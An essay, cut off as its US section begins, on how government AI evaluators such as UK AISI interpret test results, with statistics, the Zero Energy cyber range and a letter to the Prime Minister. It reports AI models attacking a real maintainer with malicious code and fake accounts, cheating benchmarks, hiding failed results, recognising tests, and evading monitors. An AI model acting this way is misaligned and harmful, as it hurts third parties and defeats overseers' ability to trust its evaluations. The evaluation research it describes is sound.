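# How government AI evaluators can stay credible when asked for a yes or no

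## What government AI evaluators do, and why a test result is not yet a verdict

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models and reports what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to keep a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse questions about nerve agents. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American counterpart, part of the federal standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Both belong to a ten-member international network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the other members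 as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore.

Ministers, companies and the public ask government AI evaluators whether a model is safe to release. A yes or no is a verdict, a conclusion that settles what to do, such as release, delay or withdraw the model. Testing produces a finding, which states what the evidence shows and how uncertain it is, but leaves that decision open. Getting from a finding to a verdict is among the least settled parts of the field. The NAAIMES network's joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), explains how to choose, run and debug automated tests, but puts interpreting the results outside its scope. NIST still lists how practitioners can "appropriately interpret and act on" results as an open question.

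### Access and the kinds of test

AISI and CAISI get access to unreleased models by agreement with the companies that build them. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post published before its change of name, UK AISI asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which answers without the usual refusals. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). Testers turn the safeguards off to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them, and leave them on to learn how hard that is. They need both measurements because a very capable model can be well guarded and a fairly weak one hardly guarded at all.

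Automated question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The model answers hundreds of questions on a subject such as virology, and a second language model grades the answers using a marking scheme written by experts. Testers check the automatic grades against those of human graders. The method can cover many topics in a few days, but answering exam questions differs from how people normally use models, and UK AISI warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

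In red teaming, experts attack a model's safeguards, spending hours trying to coax or trick it into giving help that it should refuse. A trick that works is called a jailbreak. UK AISI ran one red-teaming exercise on biological risks with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of vulnerabilities. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which summarizes two years of tests, the safeguards of every system that AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way, though they were improving. Red teaming examines a few areas in depth, and testers usually try each scenario only once.

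Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a minister worried about misuse wants to know. Researchers give a task to two groups of people, often novices. One group can use the model, while the other has existing tools such as internet search, and the researchers compare how well each group does. The task has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one, and the studies are slow and need careful design. American guidance on them is very new. NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as a draft for comment on 24 November 2026.

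In long agent tests, the model works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system, which makes success easy to score. Governments have also tested agents jointly. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes one such exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

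All this has to fit into the time before a release. AISI's early plan had three tiers: a week or two of automated tests, including quality checks; another week or two of manual work if the results looked worrying; and then several weeks of expert attacks and perhaps an uplift study. To keep time pressure from distorting the results, the institute writes and approves its experiments, and a draft of the report, before it receives the model.

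### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model to help with a poison, and every attempt fails. If each attempt has a true chance q of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. With any higher rate, the testers would have seen at least one success more than 95 times in 100. For n attempts with no successes, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

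An upper bound of 1% is little reassurance for a product with millions of users. A model that gives way once in 10,000 attempts would get through the 300-trial test without a failure 97 times out of 100, but would give way about 100 times in every million attempts. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent. If the model always treats the same prompt the same way, running 30 prompts ten times each gives only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10%. Even then, the bound applies only to prompts drawn at random from the testers' pool, while attackers search for a prompt that works and share it.

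Scores in the middle of the range need the same care. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions the testers asked. It leaves out other sources of error, and for AI models, these are probably larger.

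One reason a test result is not yet a verdict is incomplete elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, such as by rewording prompts, giving it more time to reason, adding tools or fine-tuning it. Success at a dangerous task shows that the model can do it, but failure shows only that it did not do it with the effort those testers made. A determined group with months to spend may do better. UK AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of a model's abilities. Testers will also overstate ability if they tune their prompts on the same questions they later report, which is why NAAIMES advises tuning on 70 to 80% of the items and keeping the rest unseen for the final run. Models also cheat, for instance by looking up a benchmark's answers online, and undetected cheating is counted as skill.

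Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to correct for. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two AISI researchers among its authors, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, but the evidence conflicts on whether models act on that recognition.

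Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the common fear that models behave well for the examiner and worse afterwards. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for substantially improved its results when the stated purpose was correct and worsened them when it was wrong. A forum post eight days later, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), found evidence closer to that fear. Adding one line to a test of Anthropic's newest model, stating that the environment measured agent behaviour, reduced the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, the same line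 reduced it only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this a tentative result from a couple of days' work, and the line was tested in a single artificial environment. Still, a tester who sees good behaviour cannot now assume they know whether the model will behave better or worse in real use.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. After a cyber test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its task, AISI staff re-ran the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that real people would be hurt. They recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence even when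 the model seems to believe that nothing is real. There is no matching rule for good conduct, since a model may recognise a test without saying so.

The tests also have narrow coverage. AISI found that a model's performance can differ greatly across areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about its ability in another. Most methods also test the model alone, while customers use it in a system with search, memory and company data. UK AISI describes how to test such systems as an open question.

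Even a good finding goes out of date. After release, a developer may add web search or open the model to fine-tuning, and outsiders may publish a new jailbreak or better software for running agents. The model's practical abilities can grow without any change to its weights. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tests leading systems both before and after deployment. This helps, but a verdict of "safe" issued in March has no expiry date, even though the evidence for it will become outdated.

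### Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it

Better tests would narrow these gaps but still not provide a verdict, because estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it are separate activities. A committee of the US National Research Council drew this distinction in its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, after years of quarrels over how federal agencies judged suspected carcinogens. It called the first activity risk assessment, which covers how likely and how bad a harm is, and the second risk management, which involves weighing costs, benefits and values.

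It divided assessment into four steps: establish whether a substance can cause the harm, work out how the harm grows with the dose, estimate how many people receive what dose, and combine these into a statement of the risk with its uncertainties. AI tests cover these steps unevenly. Question sets and agent tests mostly measure the hazard, meaning whether the model has a dangerous ability. Uplift studies measure the size of the effect, and attacks on safeguards test one part of exposure. No test of a model can show how many people want to do the harm or what else stands in their way. AISI acknowledged in its early post that it could not turn test results into assessments of risk without detailed modelling of the paths to harm.

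The committee recognized that assessment involved judgment as well as measurement. Where the science allowed several plausible inferences, for example from high doses in rats to low doses in people, someone had to choose one, and the committee wanted agencies to publish guidelines for that choice. It asked for a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management but declined to recommend putting them in separate institutions.

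A little algebra shows what management adds. Let p be the probability that releasing a model leads to serious harm, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of a delay that turns out to be needless. Release has an expected cost of pL. Withholding costs C only if the model would have been harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Withholding is the better choice when pL exceeds (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

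p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability at which one action becomes better than the other. If a harmful release would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%, and a tester who puts p at 5% must say "withhold". If it would be 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, and the same tester with the same evidence must say "release". Laboratory tests don't measure the ratio of L to C, because it depends on how one weighs lives against lost medical research, or a company's revenue against a city's water supply.

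This simplified calculation assumes that delay prevents the harm entirely, and it leaves out intermediate options such as release to vetted customers. But it can also be used to find how large L must be, relative to C, to justify withholding at a given p. At p = 5%, the two actions break even when L is 19 times C. An evaluator could report only that figure and leave others to judge whether a harmful release is more than 19 times as bad as a needless delay, in which case withholding is the better choice.

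This reasoning requires a value for p, and often there isn't one. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes, and that is a fair description of the gravest AI harms. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't change the decision. If one group of experts puts p at 0.5% and another at 20%, both will release when L is only twice C (a threshold of 33%), and both will withhold when L is 999 times C (a threshold of 0.1%). When L is 9 times C (a threshold of 10%), they split, and an evaluator who gives a yes or no has silently sided with one group. When the experts cannot list the outcomes, L is missing too, and the formula gives no guidance.

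### Can scientists leave the value judgement to someone else?

Philosophers of science had much the same argument in the 1950s. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, we would want more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concluded that making value judgements is part of a scientist's job because accepting hypotheses is.

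Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others act on that probability. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child faces different stakes from a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, so a single "accept" or "reject" cannot serve them both, but a probability can. Applied to AI, Jeffrey's position is that the evaluator states p and the minister supplies C and L.

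Rudner had anticipated this argument, and objected that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a further claim about that confidence, and on this point Jeffrey seems to be right. Heather Douglas raised a more damaging objection in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) and later in a book. A scientist's probability depends on many smaller decisions made earlier, each with its own risk of error. Douglas's main example is a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists read the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Someone has to decide how to classify a borderline slide, and a habit of calling doubtful cases malignant favours the public over industry, while a habit of calling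 them benign does the opposite.

AI testers also have to judge borderline cases. Suppose that in the clean run of 300 attempts, six answers were vague enough that a strict grader would have marked them as dangerous help. The upper bound on the attacker's success rate is 1% if those answers count as refusals and about 4% if they count as successes. Deciding when to stop eliciting is the same kind of choice. Douglas concluded that values may help settle how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. A tester therefore cannot mark an answer as harmless because a delay would be awkward.

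Douglas's argument shows that p is not free of values, but it does not follow that the evaluator should issue the verdict. The tester in the example can publish both bounds and explain the six answers, which hides far less of the judgement than a bare "safe" would. Gregor Betz defended roughly this approach in 2013, arguing that scientists can hedge a claim until no reasonable person would dispute it. However, a range wide enough to be beyond dispute may be of no use to an official who has to decide soon.

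### Credible, relevant and legitimate

That drawback is one case of a wider problem that David Cash and colleagues described in "Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development" (2003), a study of how scientific advice influences action. They found that advice needs credibility (technically sound evidence and arguments), salience (relevance to the decision at hand) and legitimacy (a process that the people affected see as unbiased and as fair to their interests and views). Advice can have any of these without the others, and efforts to raise one often lower another.

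AI evaluators face conflicts between relevance, rigour and legitimacy. A plain yes before the release date is highly relevant, but it claims more than 300 trials can support. Working closely with a developer gives evaluators the access that sound testing needs, but it also makes them look like the developer's partner. Some remedies are simple. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute that testers should settle at the outset which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. This makes the work more relevant without making it less rigorous. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer, which helps somewhat with legitimacy.

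Secrecy is harder to overcome. ISED also advises withholding questions about weapons and the details of working jailbreaks, because publishing them would give attackers instructions. The advice is sound, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the test on the most dangerous subjects. They can read how the testers built it and what they concluded, but must otherwise take the evaluator's word.

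## The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not certify them

AISI was the first of these bodies to open. About a year later, its leaders said publicly that they would not call any model safe. Ministers, companies and newspapers have drawn conclusions from its tests anyway, and in November 2026 a prime minister used one of its letters to help launch a diplomatic campaign.

### A research body without legal powers

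AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority use of over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said the latest Budget had added £500 million for a package covering tests of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It gave no figure for AISI's share.

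It should be clearer which department AISI belongs to. It probably answers to either the Cabinet Office or the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 1 December 2026 AISI's website still named the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the website is probably out of date. In September a Commons committee chair had addressed a letter, published on the UK Parliament website, to the minister for AI at both the Cabinet Office and the new department. Three days later the minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported to Parliament on AISI's work from the Cabinet Office in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026).

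No law backs the agreements that give AISI early access to models, so a company can stop cooperating, and AISI cannot order anyone to delay a release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. But Anthropic gave AISI a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before releasing it in November. AISI needs no such agreement to test a model that is already public, and it has done so, sometimes jointly with CAISI.

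The government meant to change this. *Our First Year*, a late 2024 post by Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and technology chief, described plans to put AISI on a statutory footing and called this critical to giving it "the power and independence required". Two years later AISI was still working by agreement. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. A Commons committee and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, have proposed giving legal powers to a separate regulator instead.

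### Why AISI refuses to certify

Ilott and Leung wrote their post after a year in which AISI had tested 16 models. They said the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses the safety of a particular model. They added that AISI could not publish all its results because some contain sensitive material.

UK AISI chose not to certify models mainly because it judged the science "too nascent" for outside tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe, as it explained in its early post on testing. Blame was also a concern. Ilott and Leung held that companies are ultimately responsible for the safety of their models, and a government certificate would give a company something to cite in its defence after an accident.

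But the policy rules out only a verdict that a model is safe. In the same early post, UK AISI said it had begun work on capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that would signal severe risk and should trigger action. It wanted eventually to define in advance which test results would count as crossing each threshold. A model that crossed one would have received something close to a verdict of "not without stronger safeguards". Allowing only negative verdicts makes sense because a model's success at a dangerous task proves more than its failure does, but it also means the public hears from AISI mostly when the news is bad.

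### What changed with the name

The government renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Commons that the new name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which his department dealt with elsewhere.

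"Always" is a stretch, because the UK government's 2023 founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, put both safety and security in scope. The harms it described included chatbots that gave biased advice or promoted skewed or radical views. The institute's 2024 priorities still included societal impacts, such as whether AI advice is safe and beneficial. After the change, UK AISI chose its risk areas for their potential to cause severe and widespread harm and to threaten national security. Its list begins with cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse.

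The risk that people might lose control of AI stayed on the list. In his statement, which UK Parliament also published, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. AISI still studies alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend, and still tests whether AI could manipulate people. The change therefore removed less than the name suggests, mainly bias, which was the subject most likely to draw the institute into party politics.

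Critics were more concerned about AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now, a research institute critical of the large AI firms, saw it as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. The episode also showed that a minister can change AISI's remit with an announcement, since no Act of Parliament prevents it.

### The Zero Energy result

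In April 2026 Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, warned businesses that AI models were starting to do hacking work that "previously required rare expertise". Computer Weekly reported that she cited AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model. AISI had measured an ability, and Kendall used that measurement as a reason to act. The same thing happened on a larger scale in December.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network used for practising attacks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a small and weakly defended network in which AISI had planted a way in. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route.

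AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators' work (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). A model starts with a connection to the network but no account on its systems, and it succeeds if it gains administrator control of the research section. AISI told the models only the goal. The results below come from Zorz and from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

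| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve runs are enough for this purpose. If the runs are independent and the model's true chance of success is s, the chance of 12 successes in a row is s¹². This equals 0.05 when s ≈ 0.78, so the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 runs, it is about 76%. By comparison, the 300 failed attempts in the poison example could not rule out a success rate of nearly 1%.

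The bound holds only for the test conditions, which AISI stated openly. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. Zorz reports lesser caveats: AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

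Some of these conditions probably made the task easier than a real attack. The lack of defenders seems the most important, because a median run of 15 hours would give an alert security team time to act. But real companies have old machines and careless staff, which often help an intruder. AISI also noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

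AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model could reach this level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. The level required OpenAI to have safeguards in place while the model was still in development. The rating is therefore a verdict that determines what the company must do, and OpenAI issued it, not AISI. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI announced the rating at the launch a few days later, and AISI published its support about two weeks after that.

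The word "supports" is fair, since the models faced a hardened target with only a goal and did things AISI had not seen in its ranges before, such as forming hypotheses and building their own tools. The setup error is a good reason not to use the stronger word "confirms". But OpenAI defined the threshold, and if it changes the definition, the meaning of AISI's statement will change without AISI having a say.

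The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences, and the caveats hardly matter to that advice. A needless check takes some staff time, while a successful attack could ruin a firm, so the threshold for checking is very low. A minister deciding whether to press OpenAI to withdraw the model would face a much higher threshold, and would need to know how well the safeguards hold when they are switched on. The range test was not designed to measure that, so its finding can justify the NCSC's advice without coming near to justifying pressing for withdrawal.

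### What the press kept

Five articles from the technology press varied in how prominently they reported the caveats. The sample is small, and general newspapers may have done better or worse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) did best, putting the disabled safeguards, the missing security team and the setup error in its opening paragraph. Zorz gave the caveats their own section. Constantin mentioned the disabled safeguards directly under the headline, and again further down along with the setup error.

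None of the five headlines mentioned a caveat. The summaries shown in search results and on social media had none either for three of the articles: Zorz's, Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) and Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). Shanklin and Constantin both put "five hours" in the headline. The fastest of 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the median time.

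AISI contributed to this. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, announced the results on X, writing that the models "blew through" the tests and that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Constantin's headline quotes the first phrase, and Shanklin's summary quotes the second. The post contained no caveats, though de Zoete could have included "safeguards off, no defenders". The careful limits in a technical report will not shape the coverage if the head of the institute publishes a shorter, more exciting version the same day.

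### The July incident and its disclosure

In December 2025 the UK government told the public that no models in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". That finding held until July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cyber test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. AISI says no harm resulted.

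AISI stopped all related work, investigated and published its findings. In September, Narayan described the incident to Parliament, along with other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that AISI was tightening internet access, monitoring its tests in real time and strengthening the barriers around its test systems. Narayan also said that existing security practice, together with thorough monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", which is awkward for an institute that advises others on controlling AI.

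The evidence on how the disclosure affected trust is indirect, because there is no survey from before and after. Some coverage treated the affair as a vindication. In August, Eastern Eye wrote that critics had once doubted whether Britain needed such a body, but that the debate had since taken on "a different tone". It cited tests that had found models attempting cyberattacks and creating fake identities. That reading credits AISI with discovering the behaviour but leaves out its part in letting the behaviour reach a real person. Ministers did not punish the institute either. By the end of November the Prime Minister was calling it "a global asset" and offering its services to other countries.

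Disclosure probably helped AISI. If the maintainer of the software project had gone public first, the institute would have looked careless and secretive. Disclosure also gave it some standing to ask companies to report their own incidents. But AISI investigated itself, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, had told a reporter for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Anthropic published a separate assessment, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but Anthropic had built the model and had its own interest in how the story came out. An investigation by someone with no stake in the test would have done more for AISI's credibility than either account.

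### Models that suspect a test

The incident also left AISI with a measurement problem. When its staff replayed the July scenario in simulation, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that the newer models are better behaved or that they are better at recognizing tests.

In AISI's latest tests, models usually suspected that they were being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) puts the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra at 85% of runs.

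How bad these percentages are depends on how often Mythos 5.2 also raises the possibility of a test in ordinary jobs. If it did so in 90% of them, suspicion would be nearly as common in real work as in tests, and so almost worthless as a signal. If it did so in only 5%, suspicion would be about 19 times as common in tests, and a model disposed to behave well only when tested would be able to do so. An evaluator that publishes the rate in tests should try to publish the rate in ordinary jobs too, which would require data on real use that only the companies hold.

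The Zero Energy result is fairly safe from this problem. A model that suspected a test and held back would have scored below its true ability, so test recognition cannot explain the 12 successes. Recognition does weaken findings that a model behaves well when nobody is checking, which are the findings ministers would most like to have.

### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) argues that AI companies are using AI to speed up their own research while the means of overseeing that research get weaker. Some of the sentences that Burnham and the press quoted from it commit the directors to much more than others.

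The first is close to plain fact. The directors wrote that AI abilities are advancing rapidly and that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". They were a little more careful about the effect, citing "evidence that this is accelerating development" without giving a rate in that sentence. The figures elsewhere in the letter come from the companies, and Faisal reports two of them. OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, and Anthropic said that AI had led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. AISI's tests cannot produce such figures, so the institute depends on what companies tell it about its most important subject.

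The directors added that it is "highly uncertain" how far the trend will go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They gave no probability or date.

The directors also told Burnham, in much stronger terms, that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Few specialists would dispute this as a claim about present knowledge, but it sets a very high bar, because ensuring something means guaranteeing it. The sentence would still be true if a model followed its developers' intentions 9,999 times in 10,000, yet a hurried reader may conclude that models usually fail to do so.

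The directors also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety and security techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. That is different from evidence that the techniques will fail. Whether readers find the lack of evidence alarming depends on whether they think developers should have to prove safety before going further or critics should have to prove danger. The directors did not say which view they held.

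They then connected the two trends. AI systems could do more of the work of AI development, and that work could speed up, while "the ability to monitor those systems weakens". In AISI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed transcripts of another model's work and missed known safety violations in 19% of them. When AISI also showed it the other model's written reasoning, it missed violations in 51%. This is the most useful evidence in the letter, because companies now use one AI to monitor another.

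The conclusion has the most hedges. The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to oversee and control them. The claim applies only "on the current course", and the consequences for harm are only "potentially significant". Counting "could", that makes five qualifications, which together leave very little that anyone could disprove. Anything with a probability above zero "could" happen, so someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 70% could both agree with the sentence. Under the threshold formula, those two people may need to take opposite actions.

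The directors could have said what would change their minds, for instance which results next spring would make them more or less worried, even if giving a number might have been falsely precise. They could have drawn on AISI's *Technical primer* on how AI is being used to build AI, published the day after the letter was written, which discusses what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. It also notes that "progress could slow down as well as speed up", a possibility missing from the passages that Burnham read out.

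None of the quoted sentences recommends a pause, a licensing system or a new law. By that measure, the directors reported only a finding and left the decision to ministers, as the separation of risk assessment from risk management requires.

### What the Prime Minister did with it

Burnham appeared the next day before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees. The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that he read out two passages of the letter and kept "highly uncertain" in both. He promised to publish the whole letter that afternoon and did so. He also said he did not want to alarm anybody. This was a better way to handle an uncertain finding than most politicians manage.

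Between the two quotations, though, Burnham added his own comment that recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed those words to the letter. The mistake is understandable, since Burnham moved from quotation to comment without a pause, but it credited AISI with a judgement about direction and speed that, in the transcript, is the Prime Minister's.

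Written versions of the warning dropped more of the hedging within a day or so. The directors' wording was "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", but in the statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" without mentioning uncertainty. Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) kept "could" in its headline but added "soon", although the directors' quoted sentences give no timescale.

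Burnham also set out four guardrails: human control of AI, openness from developers about risks, independent checks by experts, and AI that serves the public good. He wanted other countries to agree to them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. These are risk management decisions, and a prime minister is the right person to take them.

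The timing suggests that the letter supported a policy more than it prompted one. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter's date. A government does not usually design a Cabinet committee and a diplomatic campaign overnight. The timing does not make the directors' findings wrong, but the public encountered them as part of a political launch, which gives people who distrust Burnham a reason to distrust AISI that has nothing to do with its tests.

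### Close to ministers and close to companies

AISI's defenders think it works because it is inside government. Its founding document argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. An outside body could not easily have brought the NCSC in to review Zero Energy. AISI's closeness to the Prime Minister also means that somebody reads its results. Jade Leung, its technology chief, has simultaneously served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

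AISI also has reasons to stay close to the companies. Its testers need access to the models and colleagues who understand how they work. AISI's leaders have included former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and few people learn to test frontier models outside such companies. In its early post, AISI also said the public benefits, because a developer that hears about a specific weakness can fix it before release.

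That post gave independence and freedom from conflicts of interest as reasons to trust outside evaluators, and in its next point called the evaluator "a constructive partner" to developers. An evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to be gentle with them. Liam Byrne, an MP on the Liaison Committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence published by an evaluator he did not name. A company that sets the terms of access may also limit what the evaluator can publish.

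On the whole, AISI's public record counts against the charge that the companies have captured it, because its findings would probably be milder if they had. AISI has reported that testers could get past the safeguards of every system it examined, that a leading Anthropic model attacked strangers, and that OpenAI's newest model hid failed results from reviewers. The Zero Energy result is weaker evidence of independence, because it agreed with a rating OpenAI had already given itself, and a company can use such a rating to advertise how powerful its model is. The public record also cannot show what AISI chose not to publish.

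The same check is harder to run on AISI's independence from ministers. They fund it, changed its name and remit, and have now asked it to publish details of new international standards in time for a G20 meeting in mid-December. That brings AISI closer to writing the rules it would test models against. The November letter contained unwelcome news about AI, but the Prime Minister himself asked AISI to publish it, so it is little evidence of what would happen to a letter that undercut his policy.

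## The US testing centre and the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

CAISI does much the same work as AISI on far less money, and the White House has interfered with it more openly. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already on sale, which the British government has no clear power to do. CAISI had apparently tested one of them a few days earlier. The people who imposed the order seem to have given CAISI's results little weight at the time, and somewhat more when they wanted to lift the order.

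### Renamed and redirected

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order that Joe Biden signed in 2023. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI. It went on testing models, though Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that observers had expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding AI up.

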